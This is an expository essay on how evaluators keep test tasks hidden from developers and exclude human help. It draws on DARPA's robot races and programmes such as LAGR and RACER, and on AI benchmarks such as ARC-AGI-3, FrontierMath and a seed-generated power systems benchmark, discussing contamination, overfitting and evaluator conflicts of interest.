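Builders could also guess the general region of the second race, held on 8 October 2005, more than a year ahead. Route Fifty's *DARPA announces second robot race* (2004) reported that DARPA was keeping the exact route secret but had a four-year permit for several paths between Barstow and Las Vegas.

This time DARPA closed the general area around the route to teams on 29 July 2005, ten weeks before the race. In August it told them roughly where the race would take place so they could arrange travel, and it revealed the specific route two hours before each vehicle's start. The closure prevented late surveys but not the use of any recordings a team had made earlier.

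DARPA told Congress that it had closed the area to keep participants from reaching the route in advance. It also gave an environmental reason. In an addendum to the rules, quoted in the blog post *Grand Challenge Route Closure* (jjwiseman, 2005), DARPA said that the land bureau had complained about damage by teams and that DARPA could lose its permit if the damage continued.

DARPA admitted 23 of the 195 teams that applied to the race after reviewing videos, visiting teams and holding an eight-day qualifying event. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. The fifth finisher, a large truck named TerraMax, had to stop at sunset and finished the next day. Its average speed of 10.2 mph implies a driving time of almost 13 hours. By DARPA's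 count, all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

The 2004 and 2005 races used different courses, so they cannot show how much the vehicles improved in the 19 months between them, although DARPA presented the change from 7 miles to 132 as rapid progress. In 2004 the vehicles met mountain switchbacks within the first eight miles, before the flatter and straighter stretches. The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep and narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. Some of the 2004 vehicles might have gone much farther on the 2005 course. There was real improvement, though, because the five finishers in 2005 got through the difficult parts, including more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees.

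The builders also knew what kind of place to prepare for. Stanford's team tested Stanley in the desert and reported that it drove itself many hundreds of miles before the race. A vehicle that passed this test could follow an unfamiliar road in a familiar type of landscape. DARPA itself noted that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments remained a challenge, and that future missions would take place in cities, close to people.

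### The cost of one day's racing

Apart from the $2 million prize, the 2005 event cost DARPA about $7.8 million. More than 200 people worked on it during the last two weeks of preparation, when the qualifying event and the race required 18-hour days. They included staff who monitored the closed route, operated the emergency-stop transmitters and crewed the control vehicles that followed each competitor. The communications network needed towers on four hilltops across 500 square miles.

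Only part of this money paid for secrecy, and DARPA gave no separate figure for that part. The money also covered site visits, biological surveys, the qualifying event and 30 leased pickup trucks, most of which DARPA would have needed even if it had published the route. Divided among the 23 starters, the total comes to about $340,000 for each vehicle's single run. Developers could not wait for another race of this kind to find out whether a software change had helped.

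### A known map and an unknown mission

For its Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, DARPA moved the race to the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to drive in traffic, merge, overtake, park and cross intersections. The finalists had just spent a week qualifying at the same base, so DARPA would have had difficulty hiding the whole setting from them.

DARPA split the description of the course into two files. On 1 November, two days before the race, the 11 finalists received the road network, which worked like a map. The mission file arrived only five minutes before each vehicle's launch. It listed the checkpoints the vehicle had to visit and their order.

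Because the teams had the map in advance, the race tested whether a vehicle could use a map to keep to its lane and find the right place to turn, not whether it could explore an unknown town. The mission file tested whether the vehicle could choose its own route through the network. Suppose the file lists a checkpoint on the north side of the base, then one on the south side, then another in the north. Even builders who know every street cannot store the full route in the vehicle without knowing this order. Five minutes was also too short for them to plan the route by hand, as the Red Team had done in 2004.

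Traffic made the test unpredictable even without secrecy. DARPA put 30 cars with professional drivers on the course alongside the competitors' robots and the official vehicles, so over 50 vehicles were moving at once. No one could predict which would reach an intersection first. The builders could prepare for intersections in general, and they had practised at the qualifying event. One course there consisted of four-way stops with different arrangements of traffic, followed by roadblocks where the vehicle had to turn round and plan another route.

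DARPA concluded that the teams had no prior knowledge of their missions, which made this "a truly autonomous driving test". The builders knew the streets, the traffic rules and the manoeuvres that the vehicles would need, so DARPA hid much less than it had in the desert. This division is sensible for a car that will drive in mapped cities, because its owner will also have a map but will want to choose a new destination each time.

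Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. Stanford's vehicle, Junior, crossed the line first after just over four hours, and Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing team, followed a minute later. The vehicles had started one by one, and DARPA also judged how well they obeyed California's traffic rules, so the first to finish would not necessarily win. Officials reviewed infractions and run times overnight and declared Boss the winner.

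### The same robot on a new course every month

The races gave each vehicle a single scored run, and the course changed from race to race, with no fixed baseline for comparison. Teams also brought their own vehicles, so a better result could come from better software or better sensors. DARPA addressed all of these problems in Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), a smaller programme that began in 2004. Its managers, Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, wanted robots to learn to cross rough ground with widely spaced waypoints (*How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, 2007). Earlier robots relied on hand-written rules and kept making the same mistakes.

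DARPA gave each of eight teams two identical robots. Each robot weighed 100 kg and had stereo cameras, a satellite positioning receiver, a bumper sensor and four computers. The teams developed software at their own sites and, about once a month, sent it to a government test group, which loaded it onto robots of the same design and ran several trials on a course about 100 metres long. The group changed the course every month so that teams could not memorise it. About 70% of the tests took place at various places on Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas, where the terrain and vegetation were different.

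Changing the course makes one month's speed hard to compare with the next. The testers therefore also ran a fixed program on each course, which they called the baseline. It came from an earlier DARPA programme and represented the best available technology in 2004. The score was

relative speed = the team's average speed ÷ the baseline's average speed on the same course.

If the baseline averages 0.5 metres per second in open woodland and a team's program averages 0.75, the team scores 1.5. If, a month later in dense brush, the baseline averages 0.2 metres per second and the team 0.3, the team still scores 1.5. Its robot is less than half as fast, but the drop in speed does not count as a decline in the software.

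To enter the second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests of the first phase. DARPA kept this threshold low so that teams could try promising methods that might not be ready in time. All eight teams passed, at 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline's speed. Jackel and colleagues compared this with an earlier finding that autonomous off-road speed had only doubled in a decade, and concluded that LAGR had cut the doubling time to less than 36 months. The comparison is rough because they were judging their own programme and the earlier finding involved different vehicles and terrain.

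The target for the second phase was three times the baseline speed. Yann LeCun, who led New York University's team, said in Scientific American's *No Directions Required* after the final test in San Antonio that the best systems had run 2.5 times faster than the baseline. Other accounts of the programme report a final gain of three times.

Dividing by the baseline does not remove every difference between courses, because the ratio depends on what the baseline is bad at. In San Antonio, the testers placed the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers four feet high. A robot that can see only about 25 feet ahead drives into the dead end and has to follow the wall to get out, while one that sees farther goes around. If the baseline gets trapped for several minutes on such a course, any program that avoids the trap will have a very high ratio, even though it might barely beat the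 baseline on an open field.

The San Antonio course also showed why evaluators should report each run separately. Many teams' robots could not see far enough to recognise the dead end on the first run. But they stored a map as they went, and after two runs the map usually showed that they had to go around the wall. Although the robots learned this without their builders' help, only the first run tested their vision on a course they had never seen. Later runs tested their memory of it.

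After each test, the teams received complete logs, so they could reconstruct the conditions and find out what had gone wrong. This was one of the programme's main advantages over the races, but it also meant that a used course was no longer hidden. A sister programme, Learning Locomotion, had the same problem. DARPA tested its 3-kilogram walking robot on manufactured boards shaped like rough ground and gave the teams each board after the test. New boards were expensive, so the testers sometimes reused an old one. They usually turned or tilted it so that a memorised sequence of steps would not work, but the teams still knew the shapes on the board.

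DARPA used the results of the monthly tests to adjust the difficulty of later courses, but some teams complained that the tests distracted them from long-term work and would have preferred longer intervals. Teams did not have to submit new software for every test, but most did. Monthly tests can pressure a team to make small improvements that will show by the next test, even if a method that takes longer to develop would work better in the end. The low threshold for the second phase removed some of this pressure, but DARPA also shared each team's results with the others to encourage competition.

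Sending software instead of vehicles made testing much cheaper. The teams could stay home and watch their robots over live video. DARPA still had to build a fleet and pay a test group, and each team received $2 million to $3 million over the programme. But once the robots were built, the testers could hold another hidden test a month later, instead of waiting a year or more for another race.

### Unmapped ground

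In 2021, DARPA began Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), an off-road programme in which teams used the same type of robot, as in LAGR, but at the speeds of the desert races. Teams from Carnegie Mellon, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington developed their software at various sites, then brought it to DARPA's experiments. Stuart Young, the programme manager, told HSToday that common vehicles, sensors and computers let DARPA compare the teams' software in similar environments and measure it against human performance.

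DARPA restricted the information a vehicle could use as well as the teams' access to the course. Under the plan for the first phase, teams would receive boundaries, waypoints and a goal. The vehicle could use a topographic map only at a scale of 1:50,000, on which one millimetre represents 50 metres, so a boulder or a ditch is too small to appear. Satellite positioning would be accurate only to about 10 metres and might be unavailable. The plan also barred maps from earlier runs. The Red Team could not have used its stored drives and detailed images under these rules, even if it had guessed the route.

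*RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (DARPA, 2022) gave the program's aim as driving off-road at speeds that keep pace with human drivers in realistic situations. The targets for the first phase were an average of 18 km/h and no more than one intervention every 2 km. DARPA also intended to make sure that a human driver could meet the speed target by more than one route between the waypoints. The human driver took over the baseline program's role in LAGR, so the evaluators could not blame an impassable course if the vehicle was slow.

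Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes software driving the university's vehicle across a field, with no hands on the wheel and no feet on the pedals. But the early experiments were not strictly unsupervised, since the target was one intervention every 2 km. DARPA counted interventions and tried to reduce them, whereas in the Grand Challenge any help from a team would have disqualified its vehicle.

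RACER also produced far more driving than a single race. In the first experiment, vehicles made over 40 autonomous runs of two miles each on six desert courses, at speeds of up to 20 mph, according to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test*. The third experiment, which concluded the first phase, took place on several courses at Fort Irwin, an army training centre in the Mojave (DARPA, 2023). For the second phase, DARPA added 12-ton vehicles (*RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024) to find out whether the same software would work on a very different machine.

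DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (January 2026), published as the programme was ending, announced that the software could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without satellite positioning or pre-mapped routes. In the final tests in autumn 2025, the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention. Soldiers also used them for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise in November. The announcement gives no average speeds, intervention rates or comparison with human drivers from these tests.

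The eighth and last experiment took place at Fort Irwin, where the teams had already driven in 2023, so the site was not entirely new even with stored maps banned. RACER's software includes trained neural networks. If their training data included earlier drives there, the networks could have learned what the local bushes, rocks and tracks look like without storing their positions.

Young also said that adapting the software to a new environment, which used to take weeks of retraining, could now take a day. This is useful to an army that can wait a day at the edge of the terrain before sending vehicles in, but success after retraining doesn't show that a vehicle could drive there on arrival. An evaluator would have to test the vehicle before and after retraining to measure how much the retraining helps.

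## How are tasks kept from the developers of software agents?

Tasks for software agents are files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them, post them online or train a model on them. An evaluator who wants to keep using a test has to restrict access to it for years or keep making new tasks. How much of the test needs hiding depends on how general the agent's ability is supposed to be.

### Four levels of generality

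Kapoor and colleagues sort agent benchmarks into four levels and specify what the evaluator should hold out at each level. They then check how many of 17 benchmarks have a suitable holdout.

| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one task, stable conditions | School mathematics problems | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
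| Task-specific: one task, changing conditions | Booking a flight, even after the website changes | Problems under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general: any task in one domain | Using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose: several domains | Using the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The delivery robot is meant to work in any town, so its evaluator keeps some streets hidden from the developers for testing. If a robot were meant to run any errand, the evaluator would have to keep whole kinds of errand hidden from its developers.

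Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even though Kapoor and colleagues counted benchmarks whose makers had only announced one. In many cases, they had to guess the level of generality a benchmark was meant to measure, because its makers had not made it clear.

WebArena shows why the level matters. If it tests particular tasks on particular websites, the evaluator should change the sites between development and testing, because real sites change. WebArena's copies stay the same, so leaderboard scores don't reflect how fragile STeP's hand-written web addresses are. An agent may also need dozens of such rules for one task. If each rule still works 98% of the time after a redesign, an agent that uses 30 will succeed only about 55% of the time.

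If WebArena is a test of general web use, the evaluator should hold out whole websites. None of STeP's hand-written rules would work on a site its developers had never seen. Kapoor and colleagues hold the makers of benchmarks responsible, because it is much easier to design a test without shortcuts than to inspect every agent for them. They don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to handle a fixed list of known tasks.

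### Private task sets

The simplest way to withhold tasks is not to publish them. But commercial models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator can test them only by sending the tasks there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, therefore keeps two hidden sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and reserves the private set for a competition on Kaggle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on these sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination.

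Every test on a semi-private set gives another company a chance to record the tasks. The evaluator cannot tell whether anyone has read the records or trained on them. A private set avoids this problem, but the evaluator can then test only systems whose developers will hand them over, which rules out most leading commercial models.

### Tasks generated from a secret seed

An evaluator can also generate hidden tasks with a program instead of storing them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of problem from electrical engineering, such as calculating the current in a short circuit or scheduling generators at the lowest cost. Each kind has one public case, and a program makes hidden cases by replacing its numbers with random ones, such as those for the properties of a network or the weather. The new numbers are determined by a seed, which is the number that starts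 the program's sequence of random choices. Anyone can read the program, but only the evaluator knows the seed.

The program keeps a new case only if a reference solver can solve it, the scorer accepts the solution and no small change to the solution would earn a higher score. As a check, Trashchenkov generated eight hidden cases for each of the 41 kinds. All 328 were solvable, and the eight cases all differed for 40 of the kinds. In the remaining kind, the agent has to find the faulty section of a network. The program had only a few sections to choose from, so it produced four different cases instead of eight.

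In June 2026, Trashchenkov gave three coding agents the public case of each kind and one fresh hidden case. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the hidden ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Cursor averaged 0.973 and 1.000, and OpenCode, running a free model, averaged 0.951 and 0.973. Agents that remembered the public answers should have done better on the public cases, but all three did better on the hidden ones, so the results show no sign of contamination.

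These results are weak evidence that there was no contamination. Codex's difference of 0.022 is less than one case out of 41. An agent that can solve nearly every problem also gains little from remembering answers, so a test this easy would not reveal much contamination even if it existed. The benchmark was also new, and Trashchenkov expects the generator to become more useful as the public cases age and models train on them.

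A new seed changes only the numbers in the problems, so a developer could write a separate solver for each of the 41 kinds of problem and score well on any seed, as Trashchenkov's reference solvers do. The generator therefore provides the holdout that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for the most specific level. To find out whether an agent can handle electrical engineering in general, an evaluator would also have to hold out whole kinds of problem. Each seed can be used for only one round, because anyone who learns it can regenerate every case.

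### New tasks and unpublished problems

A model cannot have memorised a task that did not exist when its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. This method needs no secrecy, and outsiders can check every task. But the protection lasts only until developers train the next model, and evaluators have to test models trained a year apart on different problems. If the newer model scores higher, its problems may have been easier. The evaluator also has to trust the developer about when the training data ended, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

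Evaluators can instead commission original tasks. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred mathematics problems that experts wrote for it, most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Nobody should be able to look up the solutions, but a problem's author may not know everything that others have published. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

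Unsolved problems have no answers to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on a website about questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Developers may prepare for these problems as much as they like, because a correct proof is valuable however the system arrived at it. But two successes are too few to measure small differences between systems, and a problem is no longer suitable for the test once somebody publishes a proof.

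### Hidden flaws in DARPA's cyber contests

DARPA also used hidden targets in contests for software that defends other software. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computers competed without human help. The organisers had written the target programs for the contest, so no team could study them beforehand. Each computer had to find flaws in the programs, repair its own copies and exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. It lost points if a repair stopped a program from working properly, so it could not protect a program by switching it off. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, so the results did not show how well the computers would cope with ordinary software.

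For its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025, DARPA planted new flaws in real open-source software. Teams could be familiar with the software but not with the planted flaws, much as the Urban Challenge finalists knew the streets but not their missions. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These totals combine all seven systems' results, so they do not show how well any one system did. A language model may have been trained on the same software and on reports of its earlier flaws. It could not have memorised the newly planted ones, though knowing the code could still help it find them.

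### Why ARC changed its hidden tasks

A private set can lose its value even if no tasks leak. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers tried to make every puzzle different from the others and from anything on the web, and they hid the puzzles used for official scores. This prevented models from memorising the answers, but the hidden puzzles were of the same general kind as the public ones.

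The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit this. A model makes up new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised something similar to almost any hidden puzzle. This is overfitting if the test is meant to measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems, even though the model has never seen the hidden puzzles.

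The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, intentionally or not, and offers one piece of evidence. ARC's files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor this colour code, yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

The remark is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Gemini's training data almost certainly contained material about ARC. It is much weaker evidence that anybody trained the model on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, because the public puzzles had been online for years and Gemini could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages about them. The remark also doesn't show that any hidden puzzle had leaked, or how much familiarity with ARC improved the model's score.

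The foundation had good reason to change the test anyway, because it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data or tell whether a high score comes from practice on similar puzzles or from an ability to solve new kinds of problem. It concluded that hidden tasks must differ in kind from any the public can see.

### Environments unlike the public ones

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover them by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Even their informal names are secret, because they might hint at the goal.

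ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. That is more than four hidden environments for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public environments are deliberately easy and serve only to show the format. The hidden ones are much harder, and most work differently from the public ones. This goes further than the secret method of Whiteson and colleagues, which draws the practice and test environments from the same source.

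The designers also tried to keep the environments from resembling one another. In practice, they considered two environments too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

A deliberately harder hidden set might be impossible, and outsiders could not tell. So the foundation had ten members of the public attempt each environment, and considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate environments, and the final sets contain 135. These people play the same role as the human driver in RACER, who was supposed to show that a course was passable. This testing made the hidden sets slightly less secret, because ten strangers have seen each environment.

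### Preparing for the tasks and preparing for the format

*ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of overfitting, one of which is task-specific: building an agent with knowledge of particular environments and then testing it on them. To demonstrate the problem, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying human players' moves. The foundation never reports scores from the public environments on its official leaderboard.

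Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of imitation games or write a harness with strategies for this type of game. Such preparation can help a lot. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, a small network trained to predict which moves would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden environments. When the full benchmark came out, no leading general-purpose model reached 1%, though on a different set of environments.

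Keeping the environments secret does not prevent domain-specific overfitting. The foundation tries to limit it by making the hidden environments unlike the public ones and by keeping specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. Every model receives the same short prompt, which tells it to win a game but not how.

The foundation cites an experiment to justify excluding such harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public environments, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one environment, but the score stayed at 0% in another environment. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that success in familiar environments does not carry over to new ones. But neither example comes from the three environments the researchers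 targeted, so the harness apparently did help in one that was new to them. The results suggest only the weaker conclusion that such help is unreliable.

The foundation can leave out a harness, but it has no comparable way to exclude special training, because a model trained on imitations of the benchmark's games is tested through the same interface as any other. According to the paper, preparation for the benchmark will be discounted only "to the extent possible".

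### From 0.50% to 30.16%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private set was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6, according to the paper's April revision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize. The scoring rule also counts how many moves the agent needs compared with a person, so these figures are not percentages of environments solved.

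The test conditions changed between March and July. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores of 0.50% and 30.16% are therefore not strictly comparable. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, apparently with the new prompt, so the rewording is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

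Opus 5 may be much better at coping with unfamiliar games, or it may have been better prepared for this type of game, and its score on the hidden set can't show which. Because the set is hidden, the model is unlikely to have memorised the environments, unless they leaked during earlier tests. A leak from the semi-private set could show up as a lower score on the private set. But the foundation can't run a commercial model on the private set without sending those environments to the company too, and then they would no longer be private.

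### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

Secrecy also hides tasks from people who might notice mistakes in them. Only twelve FrontierMath problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding errors in the rest. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and gave 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these warnings were probably right. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

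If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure. This had already happened on a small scale. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest problems and had to give five versions of OpenAI's models credit for solutions it had marked wrong, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Such errors can also mislead people about what models cannot do. Epoch AI had assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty when it estimated that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Since many more problems were faulty, some of that 20% may have seemed too hard only because the recorded answer was wrong.

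Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors much sooner. The hardest problems can take a specialist days, so few outsiders would have worked through hundreds of them, and Epoch AI's review relied on help from AI. But anyone who noticed a suspicious result could have checked the problem behind it.

Evaluators can also find mistakes in tasks without publishing them. Trashchenkov treats a task as suspect if every agent fails it in the same way. In one hidden case, all three agents located a network fault in the same section, but the scorer marked a different section as correct. The agents were right, because the scorer had used the wrong set of warning devices that would register the fault, and its answer contradicted readings given in the task. The reference solver had not revealed the problem because it used the same faulty function. Trashchenkov notes that this method becomes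 less useful as tasks get harder, because strong agents may all fail for legitimate reasons.

An evaluator can publish the program that generates its tasks but keep the particular cases hidden, so that outsiders can examine how the tasks are made. This works for problems that a program can vary and solve, such as short circuits in a network. Writing a program that produces original research problems in mathematics would be much harder. For such tests, the evaluator could publish old problems after replacing them. Others could then check past results, though this might come too late for anyone who had already relied on the scores.

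### Evaluators with ties to developers

People who cannot see the tasks have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays for the test. As Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. It has access to these problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else, so OpenAI has a say in who can check a test used on its own models.

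Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive permission until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI claimed a score of 25% for o3, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, acknowledged that OpenAI had tested the model itself and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the result. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and called the episode the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

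Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with its contributors. In a reply quoted in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it also said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the material for training, and that OpenAI supported keeping a separate holdout set, which Epoch AI was still finalising at the time. A verbal agreement is hard to enforce, and this one covered only training, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from using the problems to choose among versions of a model.

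*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* criticized the apparent lack of public results on the withheld part of the benchmark. Epoch AI later published such results for GPT-5.4 Pro. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI could see all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest, it could see 28 problems with their solutions, but neither the other 20 problems nor their solutions.

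If this access had helped the model, it should have done better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of those and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the rest. Epoch AI interpreted that result as no evidence of overfitting.

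These comparisons can't rule out a substantial advantage. Epoch AI had withheld only 53 solutions in the easier tiers, so the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points and is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of almost 25 points. In Tier 4, the withheld problems may have been easier than the others, which would hide any benefit from access to those others. Both tests also took place before the corrections of June 2026, so wrong answers in the key may have affected one group of problems more than the other. And because OpenAI could see every problem in the easier tiers, its staff or models could have worked out the withheld solutions themselves.

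## What counts as human help, and how is it excluded?

Hiding the test limits what developers can prepare for, but people can still do part of the system's work just before, during or after the run. An evaluator who bans help has to decide when the ban begins and ends and which human acts it covers.

### Two hours with the route

The rules of the 2005 desert race, which DARPA quoted in its report to Congress, required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times" during the qualifying event and the race. No people or animals were allowed on board. But teams could work on the route file in the two hours between receiving it and starting. The file contained 2,935 waypoints, about one every 237 feet. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, many teams copied it to their vehicles unchanged.

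Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, which had entered the vehicles Sandstorm and H1ghlander, used the two hours very differently. Thirteen route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist waited for the file in a mobile office near the starting line. They had a 1.8-terabyte database of satellite and aerial photographs, elevation data and laser scans of roads. The team had recorded the scans while driving nearly 3,000 miles through the Mojave.

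A program first drew a route. It rounded every corner into a curve, calculated a safe speed for it, and capped speeds at limits the team had worked out in months of desert trials. Then it cut the route into segments, and a manager gave one to each editor. The editors compared their segments with the photographs, maps and scans. They shifted the line so the vehicle would take tight turns like a racing driver and keep away from cliff edges. They marked stretches near gates, washouts and underpasses as slow, and paved roads and dry lake beds as fast. The managers kept reassigning the segments until at least four people had checked each one. Finally, the team's leader, William Whittaker, set finishing times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 hours for Sandstorm, and the program adjusted the speeds to match.

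The rules allowed all of this, and it was over before the vehicles moved. But people had made decisions that the vehicles would otherwise have had to make on the road, such as how fast to enter a particular bend. The edits helped the vehicles in the same way that the engineers' stored map helped the delivery robot.

Stanford's team prepared more for desert roads in general. Its technical paper, which DARPA attached to the same report, describes a group of about 50 people who wanted a complete vehicle early so that they could test it extensively in the desert. Testing began in December 2004, ten months before the race. The vehicle, Stanley, combined readings from lasers, a camera and radar into a map of drivable ground, which it used to set its direction and speed. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, told Scientific American that one of Stanley's main advantages was a vision system that made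 it accelerate when it saw smooth road ahead. Stanley could therefore make some of the decisions while driving that the Red Team's speed setters had made in the office. People had to build this ability too, but it would have worked on other desert roads, whereas the Red Team's edits were useful only on the race route.

Stanley beat Sandstorm by about 11 minutes, so a team did not need the most elaborate route editing to win. But a single race between two vehicles that also differed in their sensors, software and mechanics can't show that the editing was useless.

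The Red Team's results suggest that much besides the route editing affected the times. Sandstorm finished about five minutes later than planned. H1ghlander averaged 18.2 mph and took about 7 hours and 15 minutes, almost an hour longer than planned. The same office had prepared both routes, but H1ghlander finished about as far behind Sandstorm as Sandstorm did behind Stanley. If H1ghlander had kept to its schedule, it would have won by about 35 minutes. To measure how much the editing helped, DARPA would have had to run the same vehicle several times with the edits and several times without them.

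### Preparation inside the harness

A software agent's harness can contain the same kind of help as an edited route. People decide in advance how the agent should approach its task, and nobody has to intervene during the run. In an ARC Prize Foundation experiment with hired researchers, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but made no difference on another.

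*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that Opus 4.6's earlier failure at the first of these games was not due to the way it received the picture or entered its moves, since it could play the game through the ordinary interface once it had the right handcrafted strategy. People had supplied that strategy, so someone who saw only the 97.1% would credit the model with their work.

The ARC Prize Foundation also deliberately put as much human intelligence as it could into its "Human Intelligence Harness". This harness scores 95.3% on the public games, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly self-reported results. The foundation's adaptation of OpenClaw, a harness that gave the model memory and let it run code, scored 5.2% on the same games.

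When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the foundation decided to report official scores without any harness. It argued that a future general intelligence would not need "task-specific external handholding", and compared an AI taking the test to a person walking into its testing centre without a briefing or tools.

But some software has to connect a model to a game. The foundation's own program sent each picture as text and determined how much of the game's history the model could see, which can greatly affect the score. The line between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that outsiders first used step-by-step reasoning as a technique with the language model GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1. An evaluator who tests only what comes through the company's interface would have excluded the technique at first and later counted it as part of the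 model's ability.

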